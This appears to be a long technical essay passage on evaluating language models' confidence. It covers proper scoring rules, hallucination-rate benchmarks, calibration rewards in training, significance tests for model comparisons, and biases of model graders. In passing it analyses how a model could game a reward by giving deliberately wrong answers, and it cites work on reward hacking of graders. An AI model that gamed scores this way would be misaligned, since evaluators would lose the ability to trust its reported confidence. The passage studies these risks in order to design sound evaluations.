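The Brier score equals calibration minus resolution plus base uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to 100 claims, of which 60 are true. It assigns 0.9 to one group of 60 claims, and 48 of those are true (80%). It assigns 0.4 to the other 40, and 12 of those are true (30%). The model overrates both groups by 0.1, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and base uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19.

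A model that gives 0.6 to every claim has a calibration term of zero, which is perfect, because 60% of the claims are true. But its forecasts don't separate true claims from false ones, so its resolution is also zero and its Brier score is 0.24. A ranking by calibration alone would put this useless model first. So would a ranking by *expected calibration error*, a popular measure that sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between stated probability and actual frequency. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports this error but compares methods by their Brier and log scores, because a constant forecast at the base rate would have an expected calibration error of zero.

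Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor resolution. A user with a long enough record of the first model could read its 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.4 as 0.3, which would lower the score to 0.18. Relabelling the constant forecast would not give it any resolution. Miscalibration was also the main reason ChatGPT scored poorly on the open conjectures in geometry.

The comparison gets harder when each model rates its own answers. A model that gets 90% right has a base uncertainty of 0.09, while one that gets half right has 0.25, so part of the difference in their Brier scores comes from accuracy. A model that always answered wrongly and gave each answer a 0% chance of being right would even score a perfect 0. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities for the chosen answers, but it doesn't reward choosing good ones. Evaluators can address this by having all the models rate the same list of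 claims or by reporting accuracy next to the Brier score.

### When errors have different costs

A wrong drug dose may kill a patient, so it can do far more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Suppose a user can either accept a claim or check it elsewhere. Accepting a false claim incurs a loss of *F*, and checking a true one incurs a loss of *C*. If the claim is true with probability *p*, accepting it has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pC*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *C*).

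If accepting a false claim is as bad as checking a true one, as it might be for the film date, the user should accept any claim with a probability above 50%. If accepting a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the threshold is 99%. When a model is 95% sure of both claims, the user should therefore accept the date but check the dose. Accepting the dose has an expected loss equal to 4.95 unnecessary checks, compared with 0.95 for checking it.

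Multiplying the loss on false claims, say by nine, would build this asymmetry into the score but make the rule improper. A model that is 90% sure of a claim would minimize its expected loss by reporting 50%, and a user who didn't know about the scoring would misread that number. Weighting all claims about doses more heavily, whether they turn out true or false, keeps the rule proper because the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. Whoever sets the weights has to do so before seeing the labels.

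Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. This objection is fair for a general leaderboard but weaker for a hospital that knows what it will use the model for. Even so, the hospital would also need a limit on total harm, which an average score does not provide.

### How the choice of score can reverse a ranking

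The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score for yes-or-no claims, including the Brier and log scores, is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each possible threshold. At threshold θ, a user loses θ by accepting a false claim and 1 − θ by rejecting a true one. This is the abstention scheme in different units. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5.

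Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which users matter, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two models. In the following invented example, models E and F rate the same 100 claims, 80 of which are true.

- E gives 0.999 to 80 claims, of which 76 are true, and 0.2 to the other 20, of which 4 are true.
- F gives 0.9 to 80 claims, of which 75 are true, and 0.2 to the other 20, of which 5 are true.

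| Measure (lower is better) | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| Mean log score | 0.377 | 0.308 |
| Total cost if a false claim costs as much as a needless check | 8 | 10 |
| Total cost if a false claim costs 99 needless checks | 400 | 80 |

E separates true claims from false ones slightly better, so it has the lower loss at moderate thresholds. But it is far too confident in four false claims. At a threshold of 0.99, its users accept those four and reject four true ones, for a total loss of 4 × 99 + 4 = 400. F never gives a claim more than 0.9, so its users check everything, including all 80 true claims, and are no better or worse off than they would be without F.

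Model E has the lower loss at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.95, and model F does between 0.95 and 0.999. At all other thresholds, their losses are equal. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) generalizes this comparison. One forecast *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher at any threshold, and then no proper score can reverse the ranking. A Murphy diagram, which plots the loss at each threshold, shows whether one forecast dominates another. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to forecasts of extreme financial losses. If language models' curves were published, a film site and a hospital could each check the thresholds relevant to them, although small gaps between curves may be due to chance.

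### What current benchmarks measure

One prominent factual benchmark does penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

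The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. However, the prompt doesn't state that threshold, so a model with 60% confidence in an answer has no stated rule for whether to give it. Kalai and colleagues criticized this practice of leaving the threshold unstated.

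Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, the model gave a wrong answer to 59% and an incomplete answer or none to the rest, so 59% is not the share of its answers that were false. In late October, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 50%. The results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

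We can work out the share of answers that were false from a model's main score and its hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Carbon, correct minus incorrect is 54, and incorrect answers are 11% of all answers that were not correct. Solving these two equations gives the figures below, which are approximate because the published numbers are rounded. The last row ignores partly correct answers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
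|---|---|---|
| Main score | 54 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Questions answered correctly | 59% | 65% |
| Questions answered incorrectly | 5% | 17% |
| Share of its answers that were wrong | 7% | 21% |

The ranking of Opus 5.5 and Carbon depends on the loss function. Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers, so it would rank first on plain accuracy. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a correct one. With a penalty of 9, the same responses would give Carbon 18 points and Opus 5.5 −91. Both models might abstain more often if they were told about the penalty, so these scores don't predict how they would do on such a test.

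A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. It presumably declined to answer most questions. The main score has a milder form of this weakness. A model that never answered would score 0. Jackson and colleagues calculated that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, when the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. Such a model would rank far from the top now.

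The rate can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If its successor gets 65 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 15, it makes a third fewer errors, but its rate rises to 57%.

Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. If *u* is the share of questions that a model doesn't get right and *r* is its hallucination rate, one more guess raises the index only if its chance of being right exceeds roughly 1/(1 + 2*u* − *r*). This threshold varies by model, and is 0.83 for a model with Opus 5.5's figures and 0.58 for one with Carbon's. The index thus discourages guessing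 more strongly than the main score does. However, another part of the index, a set of 1,000 hard questions called HLE-Diamond, counts only correct answers.

Some of the company's other tests are much stricter. In its version of a legal benchmark from the firm Harvey, a single material false claim gives the whole document a score of zero. That suits a legal brief, where one invented precedent can discredit the rest, but it gives a document with one false claim the same score as a document with twenty.

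Developers also publish their own hallucination rates and can revise them. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Readers can learn little from a hallucination rate unless they know the questions, the grading method and the denominator.

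### Training models on proper scores

A proper score can also serve as a training signal. Language models already learn to predict text by minimizing the log score of each next token. Other proper scores have the same optimum, but models don't train equally well on them. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), translation and summarization models trained from scratch learned most slowly with the Brier score and ended up performing worst with it. The log score may have had an advantage, since the training settings came from earlier work that used it.

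After this first stage, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which again scores the model only on accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this is not a proper scoring rule and expects the resulting models to be overconfident.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple alternative. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score of the confidence. One might fear that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of zero, and so avoid any Brier penalty. The arithmetic rules this out. If an answer has probability *s* of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is

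*s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*².

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, and the reward rises with *s*, so the model earns the most reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. In the experiments, this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while the ordinary reward made calibration worse.

The same recipe fails with the log score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one. The expected reward for an honest answer is positive only above about 65% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier score having an upper limit, which the log score lacks, but a limit alone isn't enough. If a developer doubled the weight of the Brier term, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right would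 have an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, and the deliberately wrong answer would again be better.

*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward but also draws on the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. Its stated aim is to improve calibration without "substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss. The proof for the combined reward applies to a model that has found the best possible strategy, and a real training run may stop well short of that.

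When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, an even simpler reward can have the same effect as the Brier score. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. It receives 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right, and the negative of that probability if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that, on average, this moves the model in exactly the direction that lowers its Brier score. If developers know the right option for every training question, they can get the same result with less noise by minimizing the Brier score directly.

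If "none of these" appears only when it is the right choice, a model being trained to abstain can learn to pick it whenever it appears. The developers of this-that-model-1.0 therefore add the option to some questions that include a correct answer and to others whose correct answer they have removed, so the model has to judge whether any of the other options is right.

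## When is a difference in error between two models real?

On the five claims, which include those about Canberra and gold, model B had a mean Brier score of 0.132 and model A had 0.142. The Diebold-Mariano test helps a scorer judge whether a lead like model B's could be due to chance.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Subtracting B's loss from A's on each claim gives loss differentials of −0.03, −0.15, +0.13, +0.15 and −0.05. Their average is 0.01. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of claims to another. If the claims are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differentials divided by the square root of the number of claims. Here it is 0.127/√5 = 0.057, so the test statistic is 0.01/0.057 = 0.18.

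If two models have the same expected loss and the sample is large, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A value of 0.18 is therefore no evidence that B is better. Five claims are too few for the approximation to be accurate, so this calculation is only a rough guide. If the lead and the standard deviation stayed the same, the statistic would reach 1.96 at about 620 claims.

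The test's only substantive assumption is that the differentials have a stable average, variance and pattern of dependence. Diebold notes that this can hold even when each forecaster's own losses are unstable, because whatever affects both forecasters equally cancels in the subtraction. If a batch of claims is unusually hard for both models, both losses rise and the differential may barely change.

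### Claims that share a mistake

To allow for related errors in successive forecasts, Diebold and Mariano add the covariances between nearby months when they calculate the standard error. The order of factual claims in a test set usually means nothing. What matters is whether claims come from the same answer, topic or source, as with the two false claims about Marie Curie's 1911 prize. The scorer can put related claims in a *cluster* and allow for any dependence within it. If *d* is a claim's differential and *d̄* the average over all *n* claims, the calculation is

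standard error² = (1/*n*²) × Σ (sum of *d* − *d̄* over the cluster)²,

where Σ adds up the clusters. If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they accumulate before the squaring and the standard error rises.

Suppose two models rate the same 1,000 claims, 10 from each of 100 answers. Their mean Brier scores are 0.120 and 0.110. Each model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two models' losses have a correlation of 0.8. The loss differentials of two claims from the same answer have a correlation of 0.2.

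| Treatment of the claims | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As two unrelated samples | 0.0089 | −0.008 to 0.028 | 1.1 |
| Paired, all claims independent | 0.0040 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 2.5 |
| Paired and clustered by answer | 0.0067 | −0.003 to 0.023 | 1.5 |

Pairing the two models' errors on each claim cuts the standard error by more than half, because claims that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Adjusting for clusters of related claims raises it again, offsetting much of that reduction. A scorer who paired the claims but ignored the clusters would report a real difference that the evidence doesn't support.

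For clusters of equal size *m* with an internal correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, known as the *design effect*. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 claims carry as much information as 357 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces this way of expressing the lost information to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Checking claims from new answers adds much more information than checking more claims per answer. With 100 claims from each of the same 100 answers, the effective number of claims rises only from 357 to 481, and it can never exceed 500 without new answers.

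A weak correlation within large clusters can inflate the variance more than a strong correlation within small ones. If the 100 answers covered 20 topics, each topic would have 50 claims, and an average correlation of just 0.05 within topics would give a design effect of 3.45. Clustering by the broadest grouping that could plausibly matter is usually safest, as long as several dozen clusters remain. With fewer clusters, the standard error itself is unreliable.

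### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

In a 2012 paper, published in a journal in 2015, Diebold mostly warns about how other economists had used his test. He and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts, but much of the later literature used it to compare econometric models, by fitting two models to the early part of a historical record and testing their errors on the rest. Diebold objects that the statistic's reference distribution then depends on how the researcher fitted the models and whether one contains the other. He also objects that the method discards data the comparison could use and protects poorly against overfitting, since a researcher can try several places to split the record. For comparing models, he prefers methods that use the full sample, such as information criteria, which reward fit and penalize the number of parameters. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), commenting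 on the paper, observe that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts such as surveys, because such data are scarce.

A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed tools fits the original purpose well, because its probabilities are forecasts. A test result applies only to the two versions compared. If a developer retrains a model and keeps its name, the average differential may change, and a scorer who pools results from before and after retraining averages two different comparisons.

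Testing whether one training method produces more accurate models than another is much harder. A thousand claims put to one trained copy still reflect a single training run, with its own random starting point and data order. The researcher would have to repeat the training several times and treat each run as a cluster, which few can afford for large models. Diebold's preferred remedy doesn't help much here, because outsiders rarely have a model's training data, and a score on that data would measure the contamination that evaluators try to avoid.

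The usual test statistic can also behave erratically when two models differ only in predictors that turn out to be useless, because their forecasts converge as the sample grows and the variance of the loss differential shrinks towards zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) proposes adding a little artificial noise to the statistic, which matters only when the variance is close to zero. Two versions of one language model can raise a milder form of this problem, since they may give the same answer to nearly every question.

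### Has a compressed model become worse?

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether the compressed version is less accurate, using a one-sided form of McNemar's 1947 test. It amounts to a Diebold-Mariano test for answers scored as right or wrong. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, have a differential of zero, so the test depends only on the *flips*, the questions that just one version gets right. If compression did no harm, a flip would be equally likely to go either way.

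The smallest drop in accuracy that Kübler and colleagues highlight is about 0.3 percentage points. When they stored part of the working memory of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B in 8-bit numbers, its accuracy on 20,282 questions fell from 57.15% to 56.87%. The published rates imply that about 848 answers flipped, 453 from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this unfavourable would occur 2.5% of the time.

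This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kübler and colleagues ran two further tests, one for a drop concentrated in a single benchmark and one that combines the results of separate benchmarks, which gave 4.6% and 7.6%. They flag a model if any of the three figures is below 5%. This rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. A strict correction for running three tests would require a figure below 1.7%, and none of the three figures is that low. The tests also treat the questions as independent. If correlation between questions raised the variance by half (a design effect of 1.5), the 2.5% would rise to just above 5%. The evidence is far stronger for the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, where the same change lowered the score by 0.79 points on 25,282 questions and the corresponding probability was about 1 in 60,000.

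Ignoring the pairing would hide such differences. For two versions that are each right about half the time and differ on 10% of questions, Kübler and colleagues calculate that an unpaired comparison overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They also found that answers can flip without any harm to the model. Rerunning the same model flipped 1.3% of its answers because of tiny rounding differences, and hardware or software changes that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. Their test flagged none of these cases.

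Since only flips carry information, a tester can save money by dropping questions that rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half of one large benchmark this way and kept 86–89% of the flips. The shortened benchmark is good for detecting a change, but it no longer measures ordinary accuracy.

### When is one model better than the other?

Two models can have the same average loss even though each is clearly better on some kinds of claims. Suppose A's Brier score is 0.03 higher than B's on 500 medical claims and 0.03 lower on 500 historical ones. The average loss differential is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test detects no difference. If the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.127 within each half, as before, and the claims are independent, the test statistic for each half alone is about 5.3 in absolute value. Using B for medical claims and A for historical ones would give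 a mean loss 0.015 lower than using either model for both.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the null hypothesis that nothing known at the time of the forecast helps to predict which forecaster will do better. A scorer can apply their test by regressing the loss differential on facts available before the label, such as the topic, the length of the question or whether the models disagree. The ordinary test is the special case with no such facts. The published version, Giacomini and White (2006), adds a two-step decision rule. The scorer first tests whether the differential is predictable and, if it is, uses current information to choose the forecast for the next case.

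Giacomini and White also changed what the test evaluates. They argue that a forecaster cares about the whole *forecasting method*, including how the model is fitted and to what data, since a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast poorly. This suits language models, whose users receive a finished system and have little reason to care how it would perform with ideal training. One technical objection, which Corradi and colleagues attribute to Zhu and Timmermann (2020), is that when a forecaster keeps refitting a model to a moving window of data, the null hypothesis may be impossible to satisfy except under restrictive conditions. This matters less for a model with fixed weights. A greater practical risk is that a scorer who tries fifty topics will find a few in which one model seems better by chance, so the topics should be chosen before the scorer sees the losses.

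One forecaster may also be more accurate than another only at certain times. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) slide a short window along the sequence of differentials, find the window with the largest average in either direction, and compare that average with the largest that chance would be likely to produce. This can detect a brief period in which one forecaster is better, even if the difference doesn't show up in the full average. In their application to US economic forecasts, professional forecasters beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions and did about equally well in calmer periods.

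The short windows also help with the noise that comes from forecasters fitting their models to limited data. This noise can distort the usual test if the hypothesis is about the underlying models, and correcting for it normally requires details that forecasters keep secret. Demetrescu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the noise becomes negligible in short enough windows, so their test doesn't require those details. However, shorter windows make small, lasting differences harder to detect.

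For two frozen language models, the second benefit matters little, because the user gets each model with the effects of its training noise included. The test would be more useful for monitoring a hosted model, which its developer may update without notice. A user could score fresh claims each week and look for a window in which the model is less accurate than a fixed reference. The claims must have a meaningful order in time, so the method has no obvious use on a static list of settled facts.

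### Many models on one leaderboard

The AA-Omniscience leaderboard had 36 models in 2025, or 630 pairs. If all 36 were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, about 31 pairs would appear to differ. The model in first place would also look better than it is. If the models were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the top scorer would on average be about 2.1 standard errors better than the group's mean.

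The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 630 pairs, a difference would then have to reach almost 4 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many real differences. If the only question is whether any model beats one benchmark, there are 35 comparisons, and econometricians have tests of *superior predictive ability* for this. Corradi and colleagues extend these tests to models that overlap with the benchmark.

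Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know which model is best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason addressed this question in 2011 with the *model confidence set*, which Diebold mentions as an extension of pairwise testing. The scorer starts with all the models and tests whether they could all have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the scorer removes the model with the worst standardized loss and tests the rest again. This repeats until the test no longer rejects, and the remaining models form the set. With a 5% level and a large enough sample, the set contains the best model at least 95% of the time.

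If five models have mean losses of 0.100, 0.103, 0.106, 0.120 and 0.150, and every difference has a standard error of 0.005, the procedure would remove the fifth model and then the fourth, which is 4 standard errors behind the leader. The other three span only 1.2 standard errors, so they would all stay. The leaderboard could then report three candidates for first place instead of a winner. They may not be equally good, and a larger sample might separate them. The scorer finds the critical values by repeatedly resampling the test set, and should resample whole answers or topics instead of single claims to keep the clusters intact.

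*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a set of possible ranks for each system instead of a single order, mainly because a grader may make different errors with different systems. A larger test set doesn't remove those differences.

### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking even if they have nothing to do with either model. Suppose 98% of a set of claims are true. Model A gives each claim 0.98, the right probability, and model B gives each 0.93. The grader flips 5% of the labels at random, so the error rate *e* is 0.05. The share of claims labelled true is then

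0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932.

| Expected Brier score | A (says 0.98) | B (says 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.0196 | 0.0221 |
| Labels with 5% flipped | 0.0657 | 0.0634 |

A scores better than B on the true labels but worse on the noisy ones. A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability of the recorded outcome, which is now the label "true" rather than the truth of the claim. B's 0.93 happens to be close to that probability, 0.932. Random flips pull the best-scoring forecast towards 0.5, so they worsen the score of a model whose high confidence is justified. The problem grows as models improve, because a 5% error rate in the labels matters much more for a model that is wrong 2% of the time than for one that is wrong 30% of the time.

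If the scorer knows *e*, there is a simple remedy. Replace each label *y* with

(*y* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

With *e* = 0.05, "true" becomes 1.056 and "false" becomes −0.056. These corrected labels are right on average, although neither is a possible outcome for a single claim. The average for a true claim is 0.95 × 1.056 + 0.05 × (−0.056) = 1, and for a false one it is 0. The expected squared error is then 0.0782 for A and 0.0807 for B. A's error is again lower, by the same 0.0025 as on the true labels. Both scores are too high by *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)² = 0.0586, which the scorer can subtract to recover the true Brier scores.

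Econometricians faced a similar problem with volatility, the size of the swings in a price, which nobody can observe directly. They score volatility forecasts against a proxy such as the squared daily return. Andrew Patton showed in 2011 that squared error still ranks forecasts correctly if the proxy is correct on average, given what the forecasters knew, but absolute error can rank them incorrectly. The corrected label meets this condition, unlike the raw label.

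The correction makes the comparison fair but doesn't restore the lost information. A's lead would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 120 independent claims if the labels were perfect, but it takes about 480 with the corrected labels.

The scorer also has to estimate *e*, usually by having people recheck some labels. In this example, the corrected ranking is right only if the estimate is above roughly 2.5%. If the true rate is 5% and people recheck 100 labels, they will find two or fewer errors about 12% of the time, and the scorer will then wrongly rank B first, no matter how many claims the models rate. An estimate that is too high instead favours overconfident models.

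Graders seldom accept false claims and reject true ones at the same rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening. If the grader accepts a share *f* of false claims and rejects a share *r* of true ones, the corrected label is (*y* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *r*), which reduces to the earlier formula when both shares equal *e*. In one of their cases, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It would score a model with 60% accuracy at 66% and one with 90% accuracy at 84%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. Their confidence intervals include uncertainty from both the grader's error rates and the test questions.

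A grading error rate of 5% is realistic. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember facts about their users, two model graders disagreed with human annotators on 5.0% and 6.2% of 1,543 questions. Most of the errors came from misjudging which part of an answer mattered, so they weren't random. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found errors that ran mainly in one direction. Graders became too lenient when their prompt contained mostly examples of accepted answers, but mostly rejected examples didn't make them too strict to the same degree.

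### When the grader is a model

The correction works only if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the forecasts being compared. Suppose model A gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.2. Their squared errors should be 0.81 and 0.04. If the grader makes the same mistake as A and labels the claim true, they become 0.01 and 0.64. A single error rate can't correct for this, because the grader mislabels the claims where A is confidently wrong.

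The same thing happens when each model writes its own answers. Suppose A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers from either. It accepts 40% of A's wrong answers, because the grader and A tend to make the same mistakes, but only 10% of B's. A then scores 84% and B 78%. Correcting both scores with the average false acceptance rate of 25% gives 84.3% and 75.7%, which widens the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one. Transport-Safe Evaluation reaches the same conclusion about AI agents, whose graders' error rates can depend on the sequence of steps they read.

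A grader that is weaker than the models can even rank them in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions scored against the grader's own answers. Suppose the grader is right on 80% of the questions, and two better models get all of those right and some others too, for totals of 85% and 90%. The first model agrees with the grader on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. The second scores 90%, because a model loses credit on every question that it gets right and the grader gets wrong.

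High overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule such problems out. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader agrees with the true labels 95% of the time, its score for a model can be 5 points too high or too low, so two models need to differ by more than 10 points before their order is certain. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ordering them with certainty would require agreement above 99% for every model. These figures describe the worst case, but *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, found that in practice model graders' scores tracked human judgments poorly when the systems compared were close in ability.

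Some studies find limited favouritism among model graders. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), graders from two model families followed a written rubric and showed no preference for their own family's answers, though the study had only one model per family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten graders, but large differences between graders. Even a grader without favouritism will accept a false date that matches its own error, unless it has a reliable source to check against and follows it.

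According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Afrin and Shihab (2026) show that shared errors cannot be detected from the scores alone without further assumptions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error common to all the graders shifts their average without making them disagree, so the scores look the same as they would if the answer were better. Agreement among a panel of graders is therefore no proof of accuracy. Similarly, according to *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), neither the tests' error rates nor the correlation between their errors can be determined from leaderboard scores without true labels.

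In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a grader that compares pairs of answers and may prefer longer, more elaborate ones. Let θ be an answer's quality, let *x* be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let *c* be the grader's bias towards elaboration. The grader's choices depend only on θ + *cx*. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from *c* leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate quality from bias. In data from 48 sets of comparisons, every value of *c* fitted equally well, even after 26 times as many comparisons were collected. Statistical corrections for length therefore rest on an assumption, typically that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones.

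One way to get the missing information is to have the grader judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues did. This holds quality fixed, so the bias can be measured. For factual errors, another way is to look for contradictions, since a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses contradictions common to several models to calculate a minimum for their shared error without labels. This method misses false beliefs that all the models hold consistently, but the study finds that the models' internal activations sometimes reveal them.

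The most dependable remedy is to have people check a random sample of each model's claims, including claims on which all the graders agree. The grader's scores can then reduce the number of human labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between those scores and the true ones, the best unbiased method with unlimited grading needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an evaluation without a grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels therefore still needs at least 500, and in their experiments the reduction was usually smaller.

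Measuring the grader's errors separately for each model can require more human labels than the grader saves. To estimate a false acceptance rate of about 10% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs roughly 140 false claims from each model. If 10% of a model's claims are false, that requires labeling a simple random sample of about 1,400 claims by hand. Those labels alone would give the model's accuracy to within about 1.6 points, so the grader would add little.

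## Does a second model know anything the first does not?

An encompassing test checks whether combining model B's forecast with model A's would give a lower expected loss than using model A's alone. It can therefore show whether a less accurate model would still improve a more accurate model's forecasts, which the Diebold-Mariano test can't do.

### The encompassing regression

Suppose a user starts with A's forecast and moves it a share β of the way towards B's. The error of the new forecast is A's error minus β times the gap between the two forecasts. The user can therefore find the share that minimizes squared error by regressing A's error on the gap:

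A's error = α + β × (B's forecast − A's forecast) + noise.

The constant α corrects for any steady bias in A. If β is zero, B adds nothing to A, which means A encompasses B. If β is 0.3, the best mix gives B 30% of the weight and A 70%.

On the five claims about Canberra, gold and the rest, A's errors are +0.1, +0.1, −0.7, +0.4 and −0.2. B's forecasts differ from A's by −0.1, −0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1. Without a constant, β is the sum of each error times the matching difference, divided by the sum of the squared differences, or 0.13/0.21 = 0.62. Giving B this weight produces a mean Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.132 for B alone. But β has a standard error of about 0.87, so five claims are too few to tell whether B adds anything.

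If A encompasses B, A must be at least as accurate as B, because relying on B alone is one of the mixes that cannot beat A. But a more accurate model may still benefit from a less accurate one, so a scorer should run the regression in both directions. If each forecast adds to the other, the user should combine them. If B adds to A but A doesn't add to B, the user can drop A. If neither adds to the other, they contain much the same information or the sample is too small to tell.

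Clements and Harvey found all three patterns in US recession forecasts. Over 80 quarters from 1980 to 1999, forecasts based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates encompassed forecasts based on oil prices, but not the other way round. For the next quarter, the interest-rate forecasts and the average forecast from a survey of professional forecasters each had information the other lacked. For forecasts a year ahead, the survey average and its individual members encompassed each other, which Clements and Harvey interpret as a sign of similar information. But recessions are rare, so the tests may have had too little data to detect a difference.

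### How much weight should a weaker model get?

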